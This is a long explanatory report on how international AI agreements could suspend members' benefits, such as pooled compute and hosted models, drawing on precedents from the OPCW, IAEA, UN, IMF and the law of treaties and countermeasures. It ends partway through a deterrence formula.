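# Suspending Membership Benefits and Access to Shared Resources as a Penalty in International AI Agreements

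## What can a treaty body take away from a member?

In April 2021 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban, took away Syria's vote and its right to hold office after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Syria remained a member and was still bound by every obligation it had accepted on joining.

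This was a benefit suspension, a penalty that temporarily withholds something a state receives because it belongs to an agreement or organisation. Syria lost its voice rights, which are the rights to vote, speak, stand for election and hold office. Many organisations also give their members material benefits, such as equipment, training and funds, and can withhold those instead. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could also offer computing power and the use of advanced AI models. Several proposals for such agreements offer benefits in exchange for restraint, which implies a threat to stop providing them.

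### From refusal to expulsion

The possible steps run from the mildest to the harshest roughly as follows.

| Form | What the member loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a new request | A benefit it has asked for but does not yet receive | Running projects and all its rights |
| Stopping a project | Equipment, training or funds already on their way | Other projects, its vote and its offices |
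| Removing voice rights | Its vote, its offices and its right to stand for election | Usually its material benefits |
| Closing a shared facility | The use of a common laboratory, data store or computing centre | Usually its vote |
| Suspending all membership rights | Voice rights and material benefits together | Membership, its duties and a way back |
| Expulsion | Membership itself | Only those duties that do not depend on membership |

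The steps are ordered by formal severity, which may not match the harm they do to a member. A poor state whose cancer hospital depends on one training project would probably be hurt more by losing that project than by losing its one vote among the OPCW's 193. A rich state that takes no aid has no project to lose, so only exclusion from decisions or from a shared facility is likely to affect it.

Refusing a request also draws the least attention of these steps. A secretariat can often do it on technical grounds without a public vote, which spares both sides a confrontation. But other members may never learn of the penalty, so it does little to warn them.

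Expulsion stretches the definition of suspension because it has no end date. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, but the United Nations has never expelled a member. One practical reason for caution is that an expelled state generally no longer owes the duties of membership, including any duty to admit inspectors. A treaty body that relied on inspecting data centres would then lose access to those in the state it had most reason to monitor.

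### Sanctions from outside, and leaving by choice

Trade sanctions differ from suspending membership benefits, although the effects can look alike. A government that imposes sanctions forbids its own firms to deal with a state, whether or not the two countries belong to the same organisation. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China lost access to chips and computing power that it had been able to buy or rent on the market, rather than benefits it held as a member of an organisation, and the US government alone decides when to relax the rule.

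Companies also deny access to some countries. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Belarus or Venezuela, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). That report, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest inventory of what states could share. The exclusions it lists are restrictions on sale. They would be benefit suspensions only if the seven states had held access as members of an agreement and lost it for breaking the rules.

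In AI, it could be hard to tell a suspension by the treaty body from a cut-off by a single member. If most of the chips or models in a common pool came from one country, its government could cut off another member without the agreement of the rest. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states might renege on promised benefits, leaving recipients who had planned around them more vulnerable than before. A suspension differs from such a cut-off because it follows an agreed procedure, with a finding of violation and stated terms for return.

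Withdrawal is the member's own decision. A state that withdraws gives up its benefits and, usually after a notice period, is freed from its duties, while a suspended member keeps its duties. Suspension can soon lead to withdrawal, because a state that has lost its benefits has less reason to stay.

### Two purposes

The threat of suspending a benefit can deter a government from violating the agreement, and the suspension itself can lead a violator to return to compliance. Both effects require that the government value the benefit, expect to lose it, and lack a good substitute outside the agreement.

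Suspension may also stop a benefit from contributing to the violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides expert advice, training and equipment for peaceful nuclear uses through its technical cooperation programme, and some of the skills it teaches could be useful to a weapons programme. Similarly, a member of an AI agreement could use shared computing time to train a forbidden model, or use a shared model to plan cyberattacks. In these cases, suspension succeeds if the forbidden work slows down or loses an input, even if the government does not change its mind.

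In practice, putting pressure on a government and denying help to its weapons programme often require different measures. Removing Syria's vote could put pressure on Damascus, but it did not remove any material from Syria's chemical workshops. Medical projects are harder to decide on. Stopping them would put pressure on the government, which would feel the loss, but a body that only wants to deny help to a weapons programme has every reason to let them continue.

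The two aims also call for different timing. A suspension meant to deny a violator access works best immediately, possibly before investigators have finished, because the violator gains more with each week of delay. One meant to put pressure on a government can follow warnings and deadlines, and may even depend on them, because the government needs time to back down without too much embarrassment. The same suspension can therefore fail at one aim and succeed at the other, so past cases have to be judged on both.

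### What an AI agreement could pool

Dennis and colleagues define international AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up access across borders to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They sort the options by stage of production: the resources that go into AI systems, access to the finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

Computing power, or compute, is the most important of the shared resources. Developers train an advanced model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units, and using the finished model requires more. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the compute for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both older models. A state that lacks compute cannot easily make its own chips, because a few firms control the critical steps in production, with ASML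 dominant in lithography machines and Nvidia in chip design.

An agreement could supply compute by shipping chips to members or by giving them cloud access to machines elsewhere. Cloud access is easier to suspend. Dennis and colleagues observe that it can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed", while a chip in a member's own data centre stays where it is. They also describe a common pool modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states pay jointly for machines that none would buy alone. Access to the pool would follow agreed criteria, and whoever applies the criteria for admission could also, if the rules allowed it, apply criteria for exclusion.

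The other resources on the list are technical talent, data, and information about how developers train their models. Building or adapting a model takes all of the listed resources, so sharing a large amount of only one may achieve little. The report does not say so, but a narrow penalty might have a broad effect for the same reason, since a body that withdrew only compute could leave a member's trained engineers and licensed data unused.

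There are two main ways to get access to a finished AI system. The first is to hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run and modify the model. The second is hosted access, where the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests through an application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. A provider can switch off hosted access immediately but cannot take back weights that someone has downloaded.

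Members would receive financial proceeds as a share of company profits, a share of tax revenue, or grants from a global fund. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer money to a gift in kind of equal value, since they can spend it on anything. The obvious penalty is for the paying body to withhold the next instalment.

Two further benefits are technical assistance and safety research, meaning work on how to test AI systems and keep them under control. Technical assistance is the benefit with the longest record in other fields. The GovAI report treats it largely as a matter of building up talent and cites the IAEA's programme as a precedent.

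Some proposals go much further and would place the most advanced AI development in a shared institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve work above 10²⁴ FLOP for a "Multinational AGI Consortium". Suspension from such an institution would shut a state out of the only place where anyone could lawfully build a frontier model, and almost no existing organisation can impose a penalty that severe.

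If a suspended state keeps building AI, withholding safety research from it may endanger everyone, including the states that suspended it. Dennis and colleagues give a parallel from space, where the United States shares satellite tracking data even with China because a collision would harm all operators. An agreement might reasonably exempt safety findings from suspension and withhold only benefits whose loss would mainly hurt the violator.

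The case for tying the rest to good behaviour draws on what the GovAI report calls a "Grand Bargain", in which access to AI benefits depends on joining and keeping safety commitments. Its model is Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US initiative that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. States that want to develop technology on their own terms object that heavy conditions can deepen the dependence that sharing was meant to relieve. The report accepts that leading states may regard this dependence as an advantage.

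### Arrangements at the end of 2026

International AI agreements so far give members very little that a treaty body could take away. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues found that many international AI initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. States receive few benefits from belonging to initiatives of this kind.

China proposed the newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it will be an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai,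 committed to "joint contribution for shared benefit". President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Although benefits are clearly part of its appeal, neither Xinhua report mentions a pool of compute or models, or any penalty for members, so it is unclear whether WAICO could suspend a member or what that member would lose.

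The United States and China, the two leading AI states, have a dialogue but no common institution. After their September summit, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the dialogue that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted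 humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, AsiaOne reported.

Closing a warning channel makes a poor penalty because the government that closed it would also stop receiving warnings, at a moment when relations were already bad. A broader arrangement does not look close either, since Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

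The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which provides expert assessment, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which provides a meeting place. It has also passed a resolution on helping states build AI capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists these together with a report by the Secretary-General on "voluntary financing options" for capacity building. If the money is voluntary, a donor that objects to a recipient's conduct can give elsewhere without a collective decision. The same publication mentions an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. The network has worked on joint testing.

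Public computing schemes are mostly national. Dennis and colleagues cite the US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource, which serve domestic researchers. EuroHPC, through which the European Union and participating states jointly invest in supercomputers, is the closest to pooled compute, but it funds and runs machines and does not police how states develop AI. Dennis and colleagues add that public computing schemes are concentrated in high-income countries.

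Poorer states more often receive AI benefits through separate deals with a government or a company. The United States pledged $100 million under its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, and Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 planned an innovation laboratory in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion programme for Kenya. In each case the provider can decide to stop, subject to any contract it has signed, and no treaty body has a role in that decision.

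## When is it lawful to suspend a member's rights?

A company or government that stops a voluntary programme is usually bound only by its contracts. A treaty body, by contrast, is bound by the treaty that gives its members their votes and sometimes their material benefits. If it withholds these without a legal ground, it breaks the law itself and owes reparation, which can include compensation.

Whether a suspension is lawful depends partly on whether the state had a right to the benefit. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, calls an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation "retorsion", and gives withdrawing voluntary aid as an example. A government that had lent another state free computing time, with no promise to continue, could stop for any reason. The line is harder to draw inside an organisation. The international lawyer Buscemi,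 in *Outcasting the Aggressor* (2022), accepts that organisations have some discretion over their services and must keep to a budget, but argues that making a member ineligible for those services takes away an elementary benefit of membership. On that view, the IAEA may turn down a member's weak project but needs a legal ground to refuse everything the member proposes.

Governments have looked to four legal grounds for suspending a member's rights: a clause in the organisation's treaty, the general law on broken treaties, the law of countermeasures, and an assembly's control over who may sit in it.

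### An express clause

The safest legal basis for suspending a member's rights is a clause in the organisation's own treaty, which every member state accepted when it joined. The International Law Commission's commentary on the law of international organisations, *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), describes sanctions of this kind as lawful in themselves.

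The UN Charter contains three such clauses. Under Article 5, the General Assembly may suspend a member's "rights and privileges" if the Security Council recommends it and has already taken preventive or enforcement action against that member. Under Article 6, the Assembly may expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, again on the Council's recommendation. Each of the five permanent members can veto the recommendation, even in its own case, and the UN has never used either article. Steininger (2021), in *With or Without You*, a study of membership penalties in regional human rights systems, recalls that some governments wanted to expel South Africa, Israel, and Serbia and Montenegro. The United States and Britain, in particular, preferred to keep offenders inside, where they would be under the pressure of international opinion. Under Article 19, a member that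 owes two full years of contributions automatically loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control.

The IAEA Statute has separate clauses for suspending assistance and for suspending a member's right to take part in decisions. Under Article XII.C, the Board of Governors calls on a state that has broken its safeguards obligations to remedy the breach, and reports the matter to all members and to the UN. If the state does not comply "within a reasonable time", the Board may, by simple majority, order the "curtailment or suspension of assistance" and ask for materials and equipment back. Suspending the right to take part in decisions is harder, because Article XIX requires a persistent violation and a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which all members sit.

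Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council, a body of elected members, first asks a state to correct a problem by a given date. If the state fails, the full Conference may restrict or suspend its rights and privileges until it takes the necessary action. The decision against Syria, OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), followed this procedure, with a 90-day deadline. Article VIII does not allow the Conference to expel a state.

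The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Under Article XXVI of its Articles of Agreement, a member that fails to meet its obligations may first lose the right to borrow, then its votes, and finally its membership. The Fund must allow a "reasonable period" between one step and the next. A 1992 amendment added the loss of votes. Before that, the Fund could only refuse loans or force a member out. It forced out Czechoslovakia in 1954.

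| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Majority | How rights return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 5: suspension | Security Council action against the member | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Two-thirds in the Assembly; nine of fifteen and no veto in the Council | The Security Council may restore them |
| UN Charter, Article 6: expulsion | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles | As for Article 5 | As for Article 5 | No provision; the state would have to apply again |
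| UN Charter, Article 19: loss of vote | Arrears of two full years | Automatic | None | Payment, or a waiver by the Assembly |
| IAEA Statute, Article XII.C: loss of assistance | Failure to correct non-compliance within a reasonable time | Board of Governors | Simple majority | No stated condition |
| IAEA Statute, Article XIX: suspension | Persistent violation of the Statute or of an agreement under it | General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds | No stated condition |
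| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII: suspension | A missed deadline for correcting a problem | Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | Two-thirds, if consensus fails | When the state takes the necessary action |
| IMF, Article XXVI: no borrowing | Failure to meet any obligation | Executive Board | Majority of votes cast | Decision of the Fund |
| IMF, Article XXVI: loss of votes | Continued failure after a reasonable period | Executive Board | 70% of total voting power | The same 70% |
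| IMF, Article XXVI: compulsory withdrawal | Continued failure after a further period | Board of Governors | Governors with 85% of total voting power | No provision; the state would have to apply again |
| Organization of American States (OAS), Article 9: suspension | Overthrow of a democratic government by force, after diplomacy has failed | General Assembly | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members |

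The triggers for suspension differ in how much judgement they require. Arrears can be calculated, and a missed deadline is nearly as easy to establish. Where the trigger is that a member has "persistently violated" the rules, a first offender can argue that one violation, however grave, is not persistent. Article 5 of the UN Charter applies once the Security Council has acted against a member, and does not mention a violation.

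Weighted voting can give some members a veto without naming them. The United States holds a little over 16 per cent of the votes in the IMF, so no coalition can reach 85 per cent without it. Unanimity gives every member a veto, though drafters have usually denied one to at least the accused member. *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) compares five regional clauses. The oldest, the Arab League's of 1945, requires the agreement of every member except the state concerned. The League of Nations also needed unanimity when it expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. Greece, Yugoslavia, Finland and China abstained, and according to Steininger the Council's president decided that abstentions did not count.

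Drafters have taken the least care over how rights are restored (last column). A member suspended under Article 5 of the UN Charter would need the Security Council to restore its rights, so one permanent member could keep it suspended indefinitely by using its veto. At the OAS, slightly more than a third of the members could block a suspended state's return, even after elections had restored a democratic government. The OPCW's decision on Syria is more exact. It lists the steps Syria must take and provides for the Conference to reinstate its rights once the Director-General has reported that Syria has completed them.

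An express power to suspend members need not be in the founding treaty. The General Assembly created the UN Human Rights Council by a resolution in 2006 and gave itself the power to suspend the Council's members by a two-thirds vote. It suspended Russia in April 2022, with 93 states in favour, 24 against and 58 abstaining. The 93 were fewer than half of the UN's members, but the vote passed because abstentions are left out when calculating the two-thirds.

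### A material breach of the treaty

If an agreement has no suspension clause, the general law of treaties may still allow suspension. Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies to a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without a legal right to do so or violating a provision "essential" to the treaty's purpose. The test depends on how important the provision is, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an important provision is enough. An inspection rule can be essential even though inspection is not the treaty's aim, because members need inspections to know whether others are keeping the main promise.

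For a treaty with more than two parties, Article 60 gives different powers to different states:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or end it, either towards the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party "specially affected" by the breach may suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and the violator. It may not end it.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty "with respect to itself" if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since one state that secretly rearms endangers all those that have disarmed.

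The violator has no vote in the unanimous decision, but a single ally among the other parties can block it. In an agreement with 29 parties, the number that signed WAICO's founding text, all 28 others would have to agree. A smaller group cannot suspend the violator's rights through a separate agreement, because Article 58 allows some of the parties to suspend provisions only among themselves, and only if they leave the other parties' rights intact.

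If the other parties suspend the whole treaty towards a violator under Article 60, the violator no longer has to keep the treaty's limits towards them either, whereas Syria stayed bound when its rights were suspended. The other parties can avoid this by suspending only the part that provides benefits, since the article allows suspension "in whole or in part".

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend a member's rights must notify the other parties of the proposed measure and its reasons, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. But a state that delays too long can lose the right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45, this happens if it knew the facts and by its conduct accepted that the treaty continued. A member that kept supplying chips for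 years after discovering a violation might therefore lose this ground for suspension.

Article 60 does not apply to provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character, such as the ban on reprisals against prisoners of war. A state whose own prisoners are mistreated still cannot suspend the rules that protect the prisoners it holds. This exception probably does not cover ordinary aid. A technology agreement does not become a humanitarian treaty just because a cancer project under it may save lives.

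The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered these rules in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The League of Nations had entrusted the territory, then called South West Africa, to South Africa under a supervised arrangement called a mandate. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared that South Africa had violated the mandate and that the mandate had ended. South Africa stayed, and the Security Council asked the Court about the legal consequences. One objection was that the League's rules gave no power to revoke a mandate for misconduct. The Court answered that a right to end a treaty because of a breach is presumed under general international law, even if the treaty does not mention it. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force, but the Court treated Article 60 as in many respects a statement of existing customary law. It found, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's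 presence in Namibia was illegal.

An organisation without a suspension clause can cite this opinion, but it only partly supports suspension, because the Assembly ended one particular trust and South Africa remained a UN member. The opinion was also advisory, and Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the two dissenters, denied that the League could ever have revoked the mandate without South Africa's consent. The Court advised that refusing to recognise South Africa's rule should not deprive the people of Namibia of the advantages of international cooperation, and that other states should still recognise acts such as the registration of births and marriages. This protects ordinary people more broadly than the exception in Article 60 and is a better argument for sparing medical projects.

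### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits as a proportionate response to another's unlawful act. The treaty stays in force, and the state taking the countermeasure temporarily stops performing one of its own obligations, such as making promised deliveries.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles strictly limit this power. Only an "injured" state clearly has it, and the Commission called other states' use of it controversial and "embryonic". The aim must be to get the violator to stop and make reparation, so punishment is not a lawful purpose. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. As far as possible, it must choose measures that allow it to resume performance later, and it must resume once the violator has complied. If it was wrong about the violation, it is itself responsible for breaking the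 law.

Under the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a countermeasure must also be "commensurate with the injury", taking into account the gravity of the violation and the rights at stake. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States moved to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the American response as proportionate, and the Commission notes that a response in the same field as the violation is more likely to be proportionate. In a later dispute over the Danube, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own side. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share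 of a common resource.

Countermeasures also do not excuse a state from its obligations to third states. If a state hosts a computing centre for five other governments and shuts it down to punish one of them, the other four can still complain that it breached what it owed them.

Organisations have less freedom than states to take countermeasures. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2012), a resolution of December 2011, annexes the relevant articles, which the Commission drafted. The Assembly only took note of the articles, so they are not a treaty, though lawyers use them as the leading statement of the law. Under Article 22, an organisation must first try other appropriate means of inducing a member to comply, and its countermeasures may not breach its own rules. Under paragraph 3, if a member has broken an obligation under the organisation's rules,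 it may take countermeasures only if they are "provided for by those rules". The 2011 commentary explains this by the close cooperation that an organisation and its members generally owe each other. It adds that an organisation that fails to use other remedies in time may lose the right to take countermeasures.

### Refusing a delegation's credentials

Before an assembly meets, a committee checks each delegation's credentials, the documents showing that it speaks for its government. This was a formality at the UN until the campaign against apartheid. From 1970 the General Assembly objected to South Africa's credentials every year, although the committee had accepted them. In September 1974 five of the committee's nine members voted to reject them. In October France, Britain and the United States vetoed South Africa's expulsion in the Security Council. In November the Assembly's president,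 Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that rejecting the credentials meant refusing to let the delegation take part. His ruling kept South Africa out of the Assembly without any use of Article 5.

Steininger reports both sides of the legal argument over the Assembly's rejection of South Africa's delegates in 1974. Critics argued that the Assembly had taken a power which Article 5 lets it use only together with the Security Council, and the UN's own Legal Counsel had given similar advice in 1970. Defenders answered that the Assembly had rejected the representatives of one regime and left the state's membership unchanged. That answer is weak when nobody disputes who governs. A credentials committee has a real question to settle when two rival governments claim a seat, but in 1974 everyone knew which government the South African delegates served.

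The IAEA's members nevertheless used the same method against South Africa in 1979 and Israel in 1982. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, wrote this method into its rules, which since 2000 have allowed members to challenge a delegation's credentials for serious violations of the Council's principles. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights but left its credentials in place. From 2016 Russia sent no credentials, and in 2017 it stopped paying its contribution, one of the five largest. In 2019 the Assembly gave up the power to suspend the rights to vote and speak, and Russia returned with full rights.

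In a 2018 report, the Council's legal directorate set out what the Assembly could lawfully do. The Assembly could exclude a delegation from its internal work, such as election observation, but not from electing judges to the European Court of Human Rights. Taking part in those elections is a right that comes with membership of the whole organisation, and only the governments' own committee could suspend membership.

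### May an organisation act without a clause?

Article 22 suggests that an organisation may not suspend a member without a clause that allows it, at least when the member has broken the organisation's own rules. Practice has been less strict. The OAS had no such clause in 1962, but its foreign ministers declared that Cuba's government had "voluntarily placed itself outside the inter-American system" and excluded it until 2009. According to Steininger, members could use the penalty for political ends because there were no legal criteria for it. The OAS adopted a suspension clause in 1992.

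Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced a larger set of cases. Buscemi lists the measures that organisations took against Russia between 24 February and 20 June 2022. For five of the organisations, she finds no specific provision that allowed the measures. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1, although its treaty allows suspension only for unpaid contributions. The International Labour Organization stopped its technical cooperation with Russia, except for humanitarian work, by 42 votes to 2. The other three were the European conference of postal and telecommunications authorities, the Danube Commission and CERN. CERN's measure was the easiest to justify, since Russia was only an observer there and the CERN Council grants that status.

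These votes show that governments will act without a clause that allows it when they agree about the offence. They do not settle whether this is lawful, because even a large majority can break a treaty. Russia's attack on another state violated general international law and the UN Charter, not the organisations' own rules, so the strict ban in paragraph 3 of Article 22 arguably did not apply. The organisations would still have had to show that they were injured, which is hard for a marine science council. The ban would clearly apply to an AI organisation that punished a violation of its own treaty.

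Repeated practice could change this over time. Under the articles on organisations, an organisation's rules include its "established practice", so a body that had openly suspended several members for the same reason, without serious objection, could argue that it had acquired the power. This argument would not help justify the first suspension.

### Duties during suspension, and the right to a hearing

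A state suspended under an express clause normally keeps its duties. Article 9 of the OAS Charter and the EU's suspension clause both require this, and the OPCW acted "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations. The state might still stop performing them, as Russia did when it withheld its contribution. Suspension under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention instead relieves both sides of the provisions it covers, except for duties that exist independently of the treaty. For example, a ban on using AI to attack civilians would survive, because the laws of war already forbid such attacks.

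No general rule sets out what hearing a state should get before its rights are suspended. The IMF provides the fullest hearing. It must tell the member of the complaint in reasonable time and give it an adequate opportunity to state its case, orally and in writing. The EU must hear the accused government, and the OPCW's Executive Council must consult the state concerned. Article 5 of the UN Charter does not mention a hearing.

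Long procedures give a government time to leave before judgement. In May 1969 the Council of Europe gave Greece's military rulers until December to restore democracy, and a 1,200-page report found severe human rights violations. On the day of the suspension vote, the Greek minister announced that Greece was withdrawing. In 2020 the Council adopted a new joint procedure that allows four weeks for a mission to the country, eight weeks to draft a plan and about nine months to carry it out. In 2022 its members suspended Russia the day after the invasion, without waiting for this procedure, and expelled it within three weeks, one day after it had given notice that it would leave.

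### A member that hides a training run

Suppose an AI agreement limits the computation that members may use to train a model, requires them to declare large data centres, and gives them access to pooled compute and hosted models. Electricity records then show that one member has run an undeclared centre for two months, probably to train a model above the limit.

Under a clause like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, the agreement's council would set a deadline, and the full membership would vote on suspension after it passed. In Syria's case, more than nine months passed between the council's request and the suspension. A training run could easily finish in that time, so the clause would punish the violation without interrupting it. A clause like the IAEA's would let a board stop assistance by simple majority after a reasonable time. If the clause covered only "persistent" violations, it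 would probably not apply to a first hidden run. Failure to declare a data centre would be an easy trigger to prove, even if the size of the model remained in dispute.

Article 60 would probably apply, since both the limit and the duty to declare are essential to such a treaty. The other members could then suspend the violator's access to compute and models while keeping its duties in force, but only if they all agreed. A single member could act alone if the breach specially affected it, for instance if the hidden model had attacked its networks. The rule for breaches that change every party's position is dangerous because a secret frontier model might well be such a breach. Every other party could then lawfully suspend its own limits and enter the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

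Governments could use countermeasures more easily than the treaty body could. A state that had promised chips or cloud access to the violator, and could show that the hidden training run had injured it, could cut off its own supply after demanding that the run stop and offering to negotiate. Withholding compute in response to a computing violation would probably be proportionate, but cutting off a model that hospitals use for diagnosis would be harder to defend. The state would be liable if it was wrong about the violation, for example if the undeclared data centre was only forecasting the weather. The organisation that runs the shared pool could not take countermeasures unless its rules allowed it, so it might have to keep serving a member that a powerful supplier had lawfully cut off.

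Two other rules could help the organisation in an emergency. Article 25 of the articles on organisations lets it plead necessity if stopping the service is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", protecting that interest is part of its function, and the stoppage does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it cuts off. That might cover shutting down an account for a few days while inspectors investigate, but would hardly cover a year. Under Article 14, an organisation is responsible if it knowingly helps a state commit an act that would also be unlawful for the organisation. The UN's Legal Counsel took a similar view in 2009, advising that peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not lawfully keep supporting army units if they had reason to believe that those units were violating humanitarian or human rights law.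 If the hidden run was using the pool's own machines, and the training limit bound the organisation as well as its members, the organisation might have to stop the service even if its treaty had no suspension clause.

The members could also reject the credentials of the violator's delegates at the next assembly. The legal case for this would be weak, since nobody would doubt which government the delegates represented. The violator would also keep its access to compute and models, because a credentials committee decides only who may sit in the assembly.

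## Do states comply because of penalties or because of help?

Even a lawful suspension may not change what a government does, and much depends on why it broke the rules. A government that hid a training run to gain an advantage might stop if the penalty were harsher. One that failed to declare a data centre because no ministry keeps a list of them could hardly respond to a penalty until it had help compiling the list. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which kind of violator is more common. According to the managerial theory, states comply when others help and persuade them, while according to the enforcement theory they comply when they would lose more than they gain by violating an agreement.

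### The case for help

The managerial theory comes mainly from Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in the US government. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this or the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to count that record in a statistical study.

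They give three reasons for their assumption. Officials have no time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the rule already in place. Governments rarely sign treaties that ignore their interests, and years of negotiation can change what they think those interests are. Most officials also feel obliged to obey the law.

On this view, few violations are deliberate. Some come from ambiguous rules. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so President Nixon's lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales to the United States voluntarily, and it was debatable whether this broke the rules. Other states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that needed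 technical help to collect the figures. States may also comply late because a treaty can require economic changes that take years. An AI agreement would probably face all of these problems, including disputes over whether a limit on training a model also covers later adjustments to it.

The Chayeses therefore want a treaty body to aim for an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, extends this argument to membership penalties and favours cooperation and openness over withdrawing a member's rights. Steininger quotes the book's observations that organisations mostly use such penalties as "a political response to issues arising primarily outside the organization", and that trying to impose them disrupts the organisation's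 work and causes resentment even among supporters. South Africa's exclusion over apartheid fits the first observation, but Syria's suspension from the OPCW in 2021 does not, because Syria had broken the organisation's central rule.

If persuasion is what brings violators back into compliance, excluding them from meetings is counterproductive, because the other members lose their chance to persuade them. Steininger cites a version of this argument that the lawyer Louis Sohn made in 1964. The argument applies to suspending a member's voice rights, but much less to cutting its computing time while it keeps its seat.

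### The case for penalties

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high and punishment rare. It argues that this does not show punishment is unnecessary, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may choose undemanding ones. The paper gives the analogy of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them after rehearsals are cut by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

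In their terms, the easy pieces are shallow treaties, where a treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually bring larger benefits, but they also make cheating more tempting, and the temptation grows faster than the benefits.

The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let G be what a state gains once by cheating, B the benefit it loses in each year of suspension, and d the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. A suspension of T years deters the state if

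G < B × (d + d² + … + dᵀ).

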